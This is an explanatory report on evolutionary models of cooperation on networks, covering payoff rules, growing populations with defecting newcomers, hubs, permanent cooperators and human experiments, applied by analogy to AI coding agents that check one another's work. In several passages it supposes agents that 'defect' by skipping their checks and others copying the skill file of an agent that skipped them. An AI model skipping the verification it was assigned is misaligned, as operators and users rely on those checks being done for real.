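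Averaged payoffs are usually the better approximation when compute and attention are limited. Accumulated payoffs assume that a lead agent with 50 links can do 50 full checks and use 50 in return. With a fixed allowance of compute, it would have to skip some checks or make all of them less thorough. In Allen and colleagues' averaged model, a cooperator's total cost is c, however many neighbours it has, and its benefit is b times the share of its neighbours that cooperate. This roughly describes an agent that has a single allowance for checking others' work and can act on only a limited amount of feedback about its own.

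The threshold is much lower if there is a limit on the help agents can give but not on the help they can use. Suppose each cooperator in the ten-agent network divides one allowance of c equally among its neighbours, and each neighbour receives its share of b. The coalescence times then give a threshold of about 1.02, compared with 2.93 for averaged payoffs. Members give their whole allowance to their lead, so a lead with a cooperating team scores very highly. An operator would therefore need to know whether hubs can use all the help they receive before relying on them to spread cooperation.

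Each link also uses compute, because an agent reads its neighbours' messages whether or not it checks their work. In Masuda's first set of simulations, charging agents for each link began to remove the hubs' advantage once the charge reached about a quarter of what each agent earned from mutual cooperation. A lead agent that reads long reports from dozens of others could easily reach that level.

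## Growth by newcomers that defect

Hubs can spread cooperation on a fixed network if the hubs are cooperators and payoffs accumulate. In a growing network, the hubs tend to be the oldest agents, which have had the most time to collect links. So if the founders cooperate, newcomers that defect join a population whose best-connected agents are cooperators. In simulations of such populations, cooperation survived at a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3 or less, even when agents had an average of 64 neighbours.

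### Persistence instead of takeover

The rule b/c > k is about takeover, but cooperators can never take over permanently if defectors keep joining, because each newcomer reintroduces defection. Defectors can take over permanently, because once the last cooperator is gone, there is nobody left to copy cooperation from. Gomez Portillo notes that this is true at every benefit-to-cost ratio and selection strength.

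A better criterion for a growing population is persistence, meaning that the share of cooperators settles at a high level while defectors keep arriving. The threshold is then the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperation persists. It is fairly sharp in the simulations. Most agents cooperate when the ratio is just above the threshold, but defection spreads from the newcomers to everyone else when it is just below.

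Saying that cooperation persists is a weaker guarantee than saying that it takes over, since a simulation can only show that cooperation lasted as long as the run did. But above the threshold, the remaining defectors depend on new arrivals. Gomez Portillo (2011) reports in *Cooperation and its emergence in growing systems with cultural reproduction* that the population becomes fully cooperative if growth stops and copying continues.

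### How the simulations work

Gomez Portillo starts with a network of cooperators and repeats four steps until the population reaches 10,000:

1. Newcomers join, and all of them defect. Each brings L links to existing agents. Under preferential attachment, an agent with twice as many links is twice as likely to receive a new one.
2. Once the population has grown by a fraction n, every agent plays the donation game with all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs.
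3. Each agent compares its score with that of one random neighbour. If the neighbour scored no higher, the agent keeps its strategy.
4. If the neighbour scored higher, the agent copies it with a probability equal to the difference in score, divided by b + c and by the number of links of whichever agent has more. All agents update at the same time.

The usual value of n is 0.001, so one newcomer joins between updates when there are 1,000 agents and ten join when there are 10,000. Each newcomer adds L links, and each link has two ends, so the mean degree is about 2L.

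For example, suppose a check costs 1 and saves 3, and a defecting newcomer links to four cooperators. The newcomer scores 12. A neighbour with 50 other cooperating neighbours scores 150 − 51 = 99, and the newcomer has a 43% chance of copying it if it compares itself with that neighbour. For a neighbour with eight other cooperating neighbours, which scores 15, that chance falls to 8%. A neighbour with only four others scores 7, so it may copy the newcomer instead, with a 25% chance if it makes the comparison.

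Defection can therefore spread among agents with few links, but it stops when it reaches agents with many. As on fixed networks, defectors also benefit less as defection spreads, because the neighbours that copy them stop helping.

### Thresholds that hardly depend on the number of links

With preferential attachment, cooperation persisted if b/c was above about 2.9. This threshold fell only slightly as L rose to 32, where the mean degree is about 64. On fixed networks of the same kind, the threshold rises with L.

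The threshold stays almost constant because additional links raise the scores of defecting newcomers and cooperators in the same proportion. A newcomer whose L neighbours all cooperate scores bL, while a cooperator with 2L cooperating neighbours scores 2L(b − c). Doubling L doubles both scores, so the higher score stays higher. But in the derivation of b/c > k, a cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector however many links it has, so additional links add to its costs but not to this advantage.

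The comparison with fixed networks does not isolate the effect of growth, because the populations started differently. The growing ones started with only cooperators, which also held the hubs, while the fixed ones started with half defectors, some of them in hubs. In *Towards a model of the human society*, Gomez Portillo (2013) made a fairer comparison, using a different copying rule in which agents also sometimes changed strategy at random. A growing network and a fixed one that both started with only cooperators gave almost the same results. Much of the advantage may therefore come from cooperators arriving first and holding the hubs, which growth is one way to bring about.

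The main simulations may also overstate the share of cooperators in a growing population, because Gomez Portillo stopped the growth at 10,000 agents and let copying continue before measuring the share. Measuring during growth reportedly led to the same conclusions. In the 2013 simulations, the share was measured while the population grew from 9,000 to 10,000 agents, and the thresholds were again low.

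### Random attachment and selection intensity

Gomez Portillo also ran a version in which agents copy according to the Fermi function, and used it to compare preferential attachment with random attachment, where a newcomer is equally likely to link to any agent. With random attachment, hubs are smaller, and cooperation needed a much higher benefit-to-cost ratio. The threshold still depended little on L.

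Weaker selection raised the threshold, but cooperation could persist at every selection strength tested. Pairwise comparison never favours cooperation under weak selection if all agents have the same number of links, but a hub's accumulated score can be large enough to make copying it likely even if β is small. At β = 0.01, a newcomer that scores 12 copies a cooperator that scores 15 with a probability of 50.7%. The probability is 98% if the newcomer instead compares itself with a hub that has 200 other cooperating neighbours and scores 399.

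### Adding links one at a time

A newcomer that arrives with L links can exploit L cooperators before anyone updates. In a second growth model by Gomez Portillo, each newcomer arrives with only one link, to an agent chosen by preferential attachment. The network also gains L − 1 other links per newcomer, each between a random agent and one chosen by preferential attachment. The mean degree is still about 2L, but most newcomers have time to copy a cooperator before they collect more links.

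This change lowered the threshold considerably and made it fall as L rose, to about 1.3 at L = 32. Building the network this way made little difference when the network was then held fixed, so the benefit comes from the order in which agents join, gain links and copy.

The 2013 simulations are further evidence that this order matters. In one network, each newcomer arrived with one random link, and the remaining links joined random pairs of agents. This network had smaller hubs than the one grown by preferential attachment with L links at once, but cooperation needed a lower benefit-to-cost ratio. Limiting newcomers' initial links was therefore more important than having large hubs. When both networks added links one at a time, however, cooperation needed a lower ratio in the one with larger hubs.

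An operator could use this by letting a new coding agent exchange checks with one established agent first, and adding partners only after the newcomer has had a chance to copy that agent's skill file.

### One newcomer against one cooperator

A simple calculation shows when a cooperator can resist a newcomer. Suppose a defector's only neighbour is a cooperator that has k other neighbours, all of which cooperate. The cooperator receives kb and pays (k + 1)c, because it also helps the defector. The defector receives b. The cooperator scores more if

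kb − (k + 1)c > b

which gives

b/c > (k + 1)/(k − 1)

With only one cooperating neighbour, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for the cooperator. With two, it needs a ratio above 3, and with three, a ratio above 2. Unlike the rule b/c > k, this condition becomes easier to meet as the number of neighbours rises.

The condition also explains why cooperation rose more than once in the simulations. When links were added one at a time, the share of cooperators rose sharply at the main threshold and then slightly again at a higher ratio. In 2012, Gomez Portillo had no explanation for the second rise. The 2013 simulations showed small rises at ratios of 3 and 2, which Gomez Portillo attributed to cooperators with two and three cooperating neighbours, respectively, becoming able to resist a defector.

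Gomez Portillo derives the condition only for a defector with one link, but it extends to a newcomer with L links. If all L neighbours cooperate, the newcomer scores Lb, and a cooperator beside it scores more if

b/c > (k + 1)/(k − L)

as long as k is greater than L. The table gives the ratio the cooperator needs.

| Cooperator's other neighbours, all cooperating (k) | Newcomer with one link | Newcomer with four links |
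|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | none |
| 4 | 1.67 | none |
| 5 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 1.29 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.11 |

For a cooperator with k = 2L, which is about the average number of neighbours, the condition becomes b/c > 2 + 1/L. This threshold is 2.25 for L = 4 and 2.03 for L = 32. It is lower than the simulated threshold of 2.9, but both hardly change with L.

The gap is plausible because many of a newcomer's neighbours have fewer links than average. In a large network grown by preferential attachment with L = 4, about 56% of a newcomer's links go to agents that already have at least eight links. The share is about 41% under random attachment, which helps to explain why cooperation needs a higher ratio there. The condition describes a single contest, so it cannot give the threshold for the whole population.

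Exact copying may help cooperators here. Under the best-neighbour rule, a defector that joins a fully cooperative network switches to cooperation if at least one neighbour outscores it. With four links and a benefit-to-cost ratio above 2.25, the newcomer has such a neighbour about 96% of the time under preferential attachment and 88% under random attachment. Its weaker neighbours also keep cooperating if they are linked to a cooperator that outscores the newcomer. These percentages don't cover cases where several newcomers join close together.

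### The cooperative seed

A small population has no large hubs, so a few defectors can take it over. Gomez Portillo measured how many founding cooperators are enough for a run to succeed by growing populations to 10,000 agents from founding groups of different sizes. A run succeeded if more than half the agents cooperated at the end. Each estimate used 500 runs with b/c = 3.5.

The cooperative seed is the smallest founding group with which every run succeeded:

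- about 100 agents if newcomers brought all their links at once
- about 20 if the network added links one at a time
- about L if agents could also update their strategies between the addition of one link and the next

Even if all 500 of 500 runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The seed is smaller when the benefit-to-cost ratio is higher. In the version with the Fermi function, it is larger when selection is weaker or newcomers bring more links.

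These sizes matter if founders choose their strategies at random. If each is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the chance that the first 20 all cooperate is about one in a million, and the chance that the first 100 do is less than one in 10^30. But an operator could instead start with 100 coding agents that check one another's work, and only then admit other agents.

In the most favourable case, three cooperating founders are enough to sustain cooperation as the population grows. If they form a chain and a defector links to the middle one, that founder has two cooperating neighbours and outscores the defector when b/c > 3. If the defector links to either end, the cooperator there scores b − 2c, which is less than the defector's b. According to Gomez Portillo, such a population remains fully cooperative if every newcomer brings one link, attaches to an agent with at least two links, and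 switches to cooperation before the next newcomer arrives.

An operator could also choose how the founders are linked. In *Introducing a graph topology for robust cooperation*, Locodi and O'Riordan (2021) designed a network for agents that copy the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours. They proved that a fully cooperative population on this network recovers if any single agent switches to defection. They also calculated the smallest network with this property and found a way to enlarge it. The proof does not cover defectors that join as newcomers and add links.

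### Populations founded by defectors

If the founders and all newcomers defect, there is never a cooperator to copy. Models in which some newcomers cooperate can show how much the founders matter. In *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, Miller and Knowles (2014) started with three agents, either all cooperators or all defectors. Each newcomer had a random strategy, brought two links and tended to attach to high scorers. As in Nowak and May's game, cooperators lost nothing when exploited.

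When the network stopped changing at its maximum size, populations founded by defectors stayed much less cooperative than those founded by cooperators. The founders mattered far less when Miller and Knowles repeatedly removed some of the lowest scorers and let the population grow back. With 2.5% removed each time, populations founded by defectors eventually cooperated about as much as those founded by cooperators, although they often took longer. Cooperation never became complete because each round of growth brought in more defectors.

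The repeated changes to the network account for part of this result. Removing agents at random also made the outcome independent of the founders, but it led to less cooperation than removing low scorers did. Miller and Knowles (2016) found in *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks* that removing low scorers also promotes cooperation when newcomers attach at random. They suggest that the agents removed are mostly defectors surrounded by other defectors. *The emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (2016) extends the approach to games played in groups, where cooperation again emerges from founders that do not cooperate.

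Under weak selection, removing low scorers works against cooperation if a copy of a random neighbour fills the empty place. In Miller and Knowles's models, a newcomer fills it instead, and half of the newcomers cooperate. An operator who removes low scorers and admits only defectors would not gain cooperators this way.

### Averaged and capped payoffs

A cooperator resists a defecting newcomer because it has more links to collect benefits from. Averaging removes this advantage. A cooperator with k cooperating neighbours and one defecting newcomer beside it has an average payoff of

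bk/(k + 1) − c

which is always less than b. A newcomer whose neighbours all cooperate has an average payoff of exactly b, whether it has one link or many. The cooperator therefore never scores more, at any benefit-to-cost ratio and with any number of neighbours. The newcomer's average falls only after some of its neighbours start to defect.

Cooperation can persist even if payoffs do not rise with every additional link. Gomez Portillo tested a cap, K, on the number of links that can add to an agent's payoff. An agent with up to K links keeps its accumulated payoff, and one with more gets K times its average payoff per link. With b/c = 2.8 and links added one at a time, cooperation persisted once K passed a critical value. That value hardly depended on the mean degree, even at L = 32, or on population size.

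The comparison between neighbours gives a lower limit for K. A hub whose neighbours nearly all cooperate scores at most about K(b − c), and a newcomer with one link scores b. The hub can score more only if K is above b/(b − c), which is about 1.6 when b/c is 2.8. If the newcomer brings four links, K has to be above 6.2. A lead coding agent with 50 partners must therefore be able to use more checks than a newcomer can, but it doesn't need to use all 50.

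Growth can also help cooperators when payoffs are averaged, if agents follow a different copying rule. Sheng, Li and Wang (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks*, analysed the donation game with averaged payoffs, death-birth updating and weak selection. All newcomers defect, but growth eventually stops, so cooperation can again be judged by whether cooperators take over the population. In one version, the population settles on a single strategy before each group of newcomers arrives, so cooperators have to take over at every stage. In an example with eight agents and two stages, the benefit-to-cost threshold was 4.6, compared with 9.0 if all eight were present from the start.

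Under death-birth updating, a newcomer competes mostly with agents two links away, so the fact that its neighbours cannot outscore it matters less. Sheng and colleagues also studied four kinds of network with 100 agents. In two of them every agent has the same number of links, and the other two have hubs. Growth raised a lone cooperator's chance of taking over in all four.

Part of that increase has nothing to do with cooperation. Without payoffs, an agent's chance of spreading its strategy to everyone under death-birth updating is proportional to its number of links. Suppose a population starts with 100 cooperators and grows to 10,000, with newcomers arriving one at a time and the population settling on one strategy before the next arrives. If each newcomer arrives with half the mean number of links, the founders' strategy has a survival probability of about √(100/10,000), or 10%. A strategy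 held by 100 random agents in a finished network of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of spreading to everyone.

Founding defectors would get the same head start over cooperating newcomers. The fall in the threshold from 9.0 to 4.6 is stronger evidence that growth helps cooperation, because the threshold measures the effect of payoffs. The head start also shrinks as growth continues. By a million agents, the founders' chance of survival would fall to 1%, so for cooperation to persist, payoffs have to make each newcomer much less likely to take over.

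Sheng and colleagues find that newcomers should not become hubs if growth is to help cooperation. Suppose six cooperators form a ring, a defector joins with two links, and payoffs don't affect which agents others copy. The cooperators then have an 87.5% chance of taking over, since they hold 14 of the 16 link ends. A lone cooperator that starts in the ring has a one-in-six chance of taking it over before the defector joins, so its chance of taking over all seven agents is 14.6%, compared with 14.3% if all seven were present at the start. If the defector brings three links, the chance falls to 13.9%, so growth makes takeover less likely.

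### How fast a population can grow

Newcomers must switch to cooperation at least as fast as others arrive. Gomez Portillo found much the same thresholds for every n up to 0.01. Somewhere above that value, cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio, and with still faster growth no ratio is enough. Under the 2013 copying rule, the threshold stayed the same up to n = 0.05, although the share of cooperators fell. An agent following that rule considered switching if the other strategy had a higher average score among its neighbours, and the neighbours' total scores affected how likely it was to switch.

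A rough calculation suggests that faster growth leaves a larger share of defectors. If a fraction q of defectors switch to cooperating at each update and no cooperators switch, the share of defectors settles at n/(n + q). With q = 0.1, that share is 1% for n = 0.001, 9% for n = 0.01 and 50% for n = 0.1. The true share would probably rise faster, since cooperators with more defecting neighbours score less and are copied less often.

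In *Prisoner's dilemma game on complex networks with a death process*, Jeong and Yu (2018) independently found that a cooperative population needs time to recover between groups of newcomers. They simulated a network without large hubs, in which agents that scored below a minimum could die. They added 450 newcomers, in groups of 50, to a cooperative population of 7,582. If at least 80% of the newcomers cooperated, longer gaps between groups led to a larger final population, until the gaps were long enough for the population to recover fully. If only 70% cooperated, longer gaps made no difference.

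Their results are less encouraging than Gomez Portillo's. After cooperating newcomers numbering more than 7.5% of the original population had joined, adding just 20 defectors left the population smaller than it was before the defectors arrived. But exploited cooperators in this model can die before they can convert the defectors. When each newcomer had one link placed by preferential attachment, the population could accept substantially more newcomers, which supports the idea that contact with a well-connected cooperator helps.

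For AI agents, the relevant growth rate is per round of copying, not per day. At n = 0.01, a population doubles in about 70 rounds, so a group of coding agents that copies skill files once a night could double in 70 days without exceeding that rate. If it doubled every week, it would grow by about 10% between rounds. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents after five days. Growing from 100 agents to that number at n = 0.01 would take about 966 rounds of copying, or one every seven and a half minutes for five days.

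## Newcomers with random strategies, chosen connections or fixed behaviour

The growth models above assume that every newcomer defects at first and later copies its neighbours. A new coding agent might instead be prompted from the start to check others' work, might choose its partners from a leaderboard, or might run on a configuration that nobody updates. Each of these differences alters the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs, and giving newcomers random strategies can reverse the effect of fast growth.

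### Random newcomers in a population of constant size

Suppose agents leave at random and a copy of a neighbour usually fills each empty place, as under death-birth updating. With probability u, the place instead goes to a newcomer that is equally likely to cooperate or defect. This is mathematically the same as mutation, in which a copy sometimes gets a random strategy. Neither strategy can take over permanently, so selection counts as favouring cooperation if cooperators make up more than half the population on average in the long run.

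Newcomers raise the benefit-to-cost threshold because they weaken assortment. A copy starts out next to the agent its strategy came from, but a newcomer with a random strategy has no such neighbour. If assortment is A, a cooperator's advantage is (k − 1)A cooperating neighbours, and cooperation is favoured only if b(k − 1)A > ck. If each agent has four neighbours and newcomers fill 5% of places on a large random network, the advantage falls from 1 to 0.91, so the threshold rises from 4 to 4.4.

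*How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* (Allen, Traulsen and colleagues, 2012) derives exact values of A for several kinds of network. Its formulas give these thresholds for very large populations under weak selection.

| Places filled by random newcomers | Ring, two neighbours | Random network, four neighbours | Square lattice, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
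| 1% | 2.31 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| 5% | 2.76 | 4.40 | 4.91 |
| 10% | 3.19 | 4.82 | 5.59 |

The lattice and the random network have the same threshold without newcomers, but the lattice's threshold rises faster as newcomers become more common. Neighbours on a lattice often share a strategy through a long chain of copying, which is more likely to include a newcomer. On a large random network, neighbours whose strategies come from the same source usually copied it recently. Allen and colleagues found that the formulas agreed well with simulations of 400 agents. They also proved that birth-death updating does not favour cooperation at any mutation rate.

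Uneven networks follow the same general pattern. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) found that raising the mutation rate hurt cooperators in every example where selection favoured them at low rates. *How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017) also found that mutation always hurt cooperation. On even networks it did the most harm when cooperators were common, and on scale-free networks when they were rare. This may be because a hub surrounded by cooperators scores too well to copy a stray defector.

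A ratio above these thresholds doesn't guarantee much cooperation. If payoffs had no effect, the long-run share of cooperators would equal their share among newcomers. Sufficiently weak selection changes the long-run share only slightly, so if a tenth of newcomers cooperate, close to a tenth of the population will cooperate in the long run, even when selection favours cooperators.

### Newcomers that link to high scorers

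Poncela and colleagues grow a population from three founders, all linked to one another. Each newcomer has a random strategy and links to two agents, and its chance of linking to an agent rises exponentially with that agent's accumulated payoff. All agents update at the same time, each comparing itself with one random neighbour using the Fermi function. The model's τ is the number of rounds of copying per newcomer, so τ = 0.1 means that ten newcomers arrive between rounds.

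When newcomers strongly prefer high scorers and the founders cooperate, the first ten newcomers attach almost only to the founders. They bring 20 links, or 6.67 per founder, and on average half of these come from cooperators. Each founder then has 5.33 cooperating neighbours out of 8.67, including the other two founders. The payoffs are:

- founder: 5.33b − 8.67c
- defecting newcomer: 2b

The founder scores more if 3.33b > 8.67c, or b/c > 2.6.

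Faster growth lowers this threshold. It is 5 if two newcomers arrive between rounds, 3.2 if five do and 2.6 if ten do, and it approaches 2 as the number rises. Each pair of new links, one from a cooperator and one from a defector, adds b − 2c to a founder's score, so if b/c is above 2, a larger batch of newcomers increases the founders' lead before anyone can copy a defector.

If all ten newcomers defected, each founder would score 2b − 8.67c, which is less than 2b at every benefit-to-cost ratio, and a larger group would lower the founders' scores further. Fast growth therefore hurts when all newcomers defect, even though it helps here.

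The calculation applies only to the start of growth. In simulations that grew to 1,000 agents with a strong preference for high scorers, about half the agents cooperated when b/c was near 3.5. With a weak preference, cooperation passed 50% only at very high ratios. When newcomers attached at random and selection was strong, almost no cooperators survived. Some of the cooperation under a strong preference may depend little on who gets copied, since cooperation could be high even when agents copied without regard to payoffs.

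Poncela and colleagues then tested whether the finished network was enough to support cooperation. In simulations with a weak preference for high scorers, they stopped the growth and let copying continue for 10,000 rounds, and cooperation fell. They also took the finished networks, gave every agent a random strategy and ran the game again. Cooperation didn't recover to any significant level.

In Gomez Portillo's models, by contrast, cooperation rises when growth stops because a supply of defectors is cut off. Here, the end of growth cuts off a supply of cooperators too. The copying rule also matters. In an earlier model by some of the same researchers, agents never copied a lower-scoring neighbour, and cooperation rose after growth ended. Letting agents occasionally copy worse strategies was enough to reverse that result.

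The test with random strategies is harder to interpret because it removed the history of growth and also made about half the hubs defectors. Poncela and colleagues report that the outcome depends on how many cooperators surround the largest hubs at the start. The test therefore shows that the pattern of links isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't separate the effect of growth from the effect of having cooperators as hubs.

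### Newcomers that copy a role model's contacts

On a fixed network, copying from a leaderboard works against cooperation under weak selection because it scatters a cooperator's copies. It doesn't necessarily work against cooperation if newcomers also copy the leaders' contacts. In *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011), each step adds one newcomer and removes one random agent, so the population stays at N. The newcomer picks a role model from the whole population, favouring high scorers, and usually copies its strategy. The newcomer links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q.

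For weak selection, a large population and rare random changes of strategy, cooperation is favoured if

b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²)/(2ν + ν²)

where ν = N(1 − q). The probability p does not appear in the formula. For 100 agents, the threshold is about 1.02 if newcomers copy half of the role model's contacts, 1.11 if they copy 90%, 2.3 if they copy 99% and 16 if they copy 99.9%.

The threshold depends on how much more likely linked agents are to share a strategy than random agents are. When q is low, a newcomer copies few of its role model's links, so linked agents tend to be recent copies of one another. Cooperators then deal almost entirely with other cooperators, and a benefit slightly above the cost is enough to favour cooperation. When q is close to 1, a newcomer copies nearly all of the links, and the network approaches one where everyone deals with everyone. In such a network, linked agents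 are no more alike than random agents, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

Random strategies also raise this threshold. If 100 agents copy 90% of their role model's contacts, but 10% of newcomers pick their strategy at random, the general formula by Cavaliere and colleagues gives a threshold of about 2.15 instead of 1.11.

Cooperation can be unstable even when b/c is well above the threshold. Cavaliere and colleagues simulated 100 agents with b/c = 3, p = 0.6 and q = 0.85, where the weak-selection threshold is about 1.07. Cooperators were in the majority most of the time and formed a dense network, but defectors occasionally took it over. The network then broke into small pieces, because defectors bring one another no benefit and newcomers no longer had a reason to prefer well-connected role models. Later a few cooperators formed a small group, outscored everyone else and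 rebuilt the network.

With the same b/c and p, such changes were about a hundred times rarer at q = 0.6 than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75. But the cooperators then lived in small, isolated groups with few neighbours to help. Total payoffs were highest at a larger q, close to where takeovers were most frequent. An operator who lets each new coding agent inherit most of a successful agent's review partners might therefore get more useful checks but also more frequent collapses.

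### Defectors in hubs

A hub that has cooperated for a long time may start to defect, for example after a faulty prompt update. This does much more damage than a newcomer that defects. A hub with 50 cooperating neighbours scores 50b after it defects. A neighbour with 60 other cooperating neighbours scores 60b − 61c, so it outscores the hub only if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 6.1. A neighbour with 50 or fewer other cooperating neighbours can't outscore the hub at any ratio.

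Simulations on scale-free networks confirm that cooperation depends on whether cooperators or defectors occupy the hubs. *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma* found that cooperation was most robust when cooperators started in the most connected positions, and that cooperators formed only small, isolated groups when defectors started there. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) found that networks with identical lists of degrees could have very different levels of cooperation, and that the number of hubs mattered less than which hubs cooperated.

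Gomez Portillo's 2012 growth models share this weakness: a defector that appears in a hub requires a very high benefit-to-cost ratio. The copying rule that Gomez Portillo used in 2013 addresses the problem by weighing the whole neighbourhood. An agent sorts itself and its neighbours into cooperators and defectors. It considers switching only if the other strategy has a higher average score, and it then switches with probability

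1/(1 + exp(−β(PO − PS)))

where PO is the total score of the agents using the other strategy and PS is the total for its own strategy, itself included.

The totals protect well-connected cooperators from a single high-scoring defector. Suppose b = 2, c = 1 and β = 1, and a hub with 50 cooperating neighbours starts to defect and scores 100. Thirty of its neighbours have one other neighbour each, and the remaining 20 have 19 others each. These other agents all cooperate and score 8.

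A neighbour with one other contact scores 0, and the cooperators it sees have a combined score of 8 against the hub's 100, so it almost certainly defects. A neighbour with nineteen other contacts scores 18, and the cooperators it sees have a combined score of 170, so it keeps cooperating even though the hub's score is far above the cooperators' average.

In the next round, the hub has only 20 cooperating neighbours and scores 40. Its 30 defecting neighbours score 2 each, so the defectors, including the hub, total 100 and average about 3. The 20 cooperators still score 18 each, for a total of 360. Cooperators now have both the higher average and the higher total, so the hub almost certainly returns to cooperation.

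Gomez Portillo tested the rule on networks of 10,000 cooperators in which each agent could change strategy at random between rounds. Cooperation survived at a low benefit-to-cost ratio even with a 5% chance of random change per round. At some higher rate, no ratio sustained cooperation. In one run with a ratio of 2, about 96% of agents cooperated on average, and the share recovered within a few rounds of each drop. When agents compared average scores instead of totals, cooperation was never stable. Adding defecting newcomers to the random changes gave almost the same results as random changes alone.

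With random changes, more links can be harmful, although they helped when defecting newcomers were the only threat. Defection then spreads further from a hub as the number of links rises, so cooperation needs the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio at an intermediate mean degree. The rule is also much better at protecting a cooperative population than at creating one. On networks that had already formed, weighing the totals considerably raised the ratio that cooperation needed.

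If many hubs defect at once, cooperation can end however high the benefit-to-cost ratio is, because the well-connected agents that would otherwise keep cooperating are now defecting. Hubs rarely defect at the same time when agents change independently. With ten large hubs, each with a 1% chance of changing per round, three or more would change in the same round about once in 8,800 rounds. Simultaneous defection would be much more common among AI agents that share a model or a prompt and so change together.

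### Agents that never change strategy

Some agents may never copy anyone, perhaps because their owners have fixed their instructions. In a finite population with noisy copying, a single agent that always defects ensures that cooperation eventually dies out, unless at least one agent always cooperates. But this could take so long that the share of cooperators in the meantime matters more than the final outcome.

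Permanent cooperators help most when copying is noisy. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, studied a very large population in which everyone meets everyone and some agents always cooperate. An ordinary agent that updates copies a member of the population with probability proportional to fitness. Applied to the donation game, Masuda's equation implies that every ordinary agent eventually cooperates if

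y > wc/(1 − w + w(b − c))

where y is the number of permanent cooperators per ordinary agent. If a check costs 1 and saves 5, one permanent cooperator per 100 ordinary agents is enough at w = 0.01, and about eight are enough at w = 0.1.

Cooperation spreads even though defectors always score more, because other agents copy the permanent cooperators, which never copy anyone. When selection is weak, the size of the benefit hardly matters, as in Wang's model where cooperators were more reluctant than defectors to change strategy. At w = 0.01, raising the benefit from 5 to 50 lowers the required number of permanent cooperators only from about 1 to 0.7 per 100.

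The advantage mostly disappears when copying follows success closely. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, used the Fermi function with β = 10. In a prisoner's dilemma where everyone met everyone, permanent cooperators had little effect on the other agents. Cardillo and Masuda then placed permanent cooperators at random on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of six links each. All the other agents started as defectors. Cooperation rose clearly only on scale-free networks, and only when more than about a quarter of the population were permanent cooperators. Each agent's payoff was the total from all its links, and the results for scale-free networks changed when Cardillo and Masuda used the average payoff instead.

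Agents that always cooperate can even reduce cooperation among the others. In *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, Si, He and colleagues (2024) simulated a donation game on a lattice with eight neighbours per agent and almost no noise in copying. Without bots, cooperators survived if b/c was above about 8.7. In that range, adding bots that always cooperated reduced cooperation among the other agents. At lower b/c, the bots increased it slightly, but it stayed under 10% even when half the population were bots. When copying was noisy, the same bots increased cooperation.

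Si and colleagues attribute the harm to the help that bots give defectors. An ordinary cooperator surrounded by defectors soon changes strategy and stops helping them. A cooperating bot keeps helping them, so they keep scoring well and other agents copy them. But one bot in ten was a permanent defector in these simulations, so the cooperating bots may not account for all of the harm. Si and colleagues also placed the bots at random. Permanent cooperators placed next to one another might do better under exact copying, because they would help each other and score more.

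In another version by Si and colleagues, each bot cooperated with a probability of 90%, and ordinary agents copied a neighbour's probability after seeing its score from one round. This time, bots increased cooperation even when copying was nearly exact, because a bot that happened to defect scored well that round, and the agents that copied it also became 90% cooperative. The same could happen with coding agents if they copied the skill file of an agent that had just skipped its checks, since the file might still contain instructions to check most of the time.

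Newcomers that never stop defecting are a greater danger in a growing population. If a fraction f of every agent's neighbours are permanent defectors, the earlier comparison between a cooperator and a newcomer with L links gives the old benefit-to-cost threshold divided by 1 − f. With L = 4 and an average cooperator, the threshold rises from 2.25 to 2.5 if a tenth of neighbours are permanent defectors, and to 4.5 if half are.

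This calculation assumes that permanent defectors are spread evenly, which is optimistic if some of them arrive early. Under preferential attachment, an agent that joins 100th with four links will have about 40 by the time the population reaches 10,000. An ordinary defector will probably have copied a cooperator long before then, but a permanent one becomes a defecting hub. At b/c = 3, a cooperator linked to this hub and 20 cooperators outscores the hub only if fewer than 13 of the hub's 40 neighbours cooperate. The neighbourhood-weighted rule could keep some of the hub's well-connected neighbours cooperating, but it couldn't make the hub cooperate. Starting each new agent with one partner would prevent such hubs only if the agent had to check that partner's work before it could get more partners.

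## Experiments on fixed networks with people and language models

In the theory, players copy one another according to a formula. People and language models decide for themselves whether to cooperate, so the rule b/c > k may not describe them. In one set of experiments, people on small rings kept cooperating only when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. In other experiments, cooperation fell even though the ratio was high enough. Language models have followed the rule only partly or not at all.

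### People on rings

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) put people on rings with one, two or three neighbours on each side. In every round, a player could either do nothing or pay 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. The number of neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio were therefore each 2, 4 or 6. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

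The first experiment had 109 students at Yale University, in groups of about eight. Each student had two neighbours and played 50 rounds with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. In seven sessions everyone kept the same position on a ring, and in six the positions changed at random before every round. Cooperation started at similar levels, then held steady on the fixed rings and declined on the shuffled ones. For a group of average size, the regression by Rand and colleagues implies about 76% cooperation in the second half of the game on fixed rings and 58% with shuffling.

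The second experiment had 1,163 people playing online for 15 rounds, in groups of about 24. It covered all nine combinations of ratio and number of neighbours. The ratio exceeded k in three of them: 4 with two neighbours, 6 with two and 6 with four. Cooperation began at a little over 60% whether or not the ratio exceeded k. By the last round, the regression estimates were about 53% where the ratio exceeded k and 36% elsewhere. Cooperation had stopped falling where the ratio exceeded k, but was still falling elsewhere. It was no higher when the ratio exactly equalled k than when the ratio was lower.

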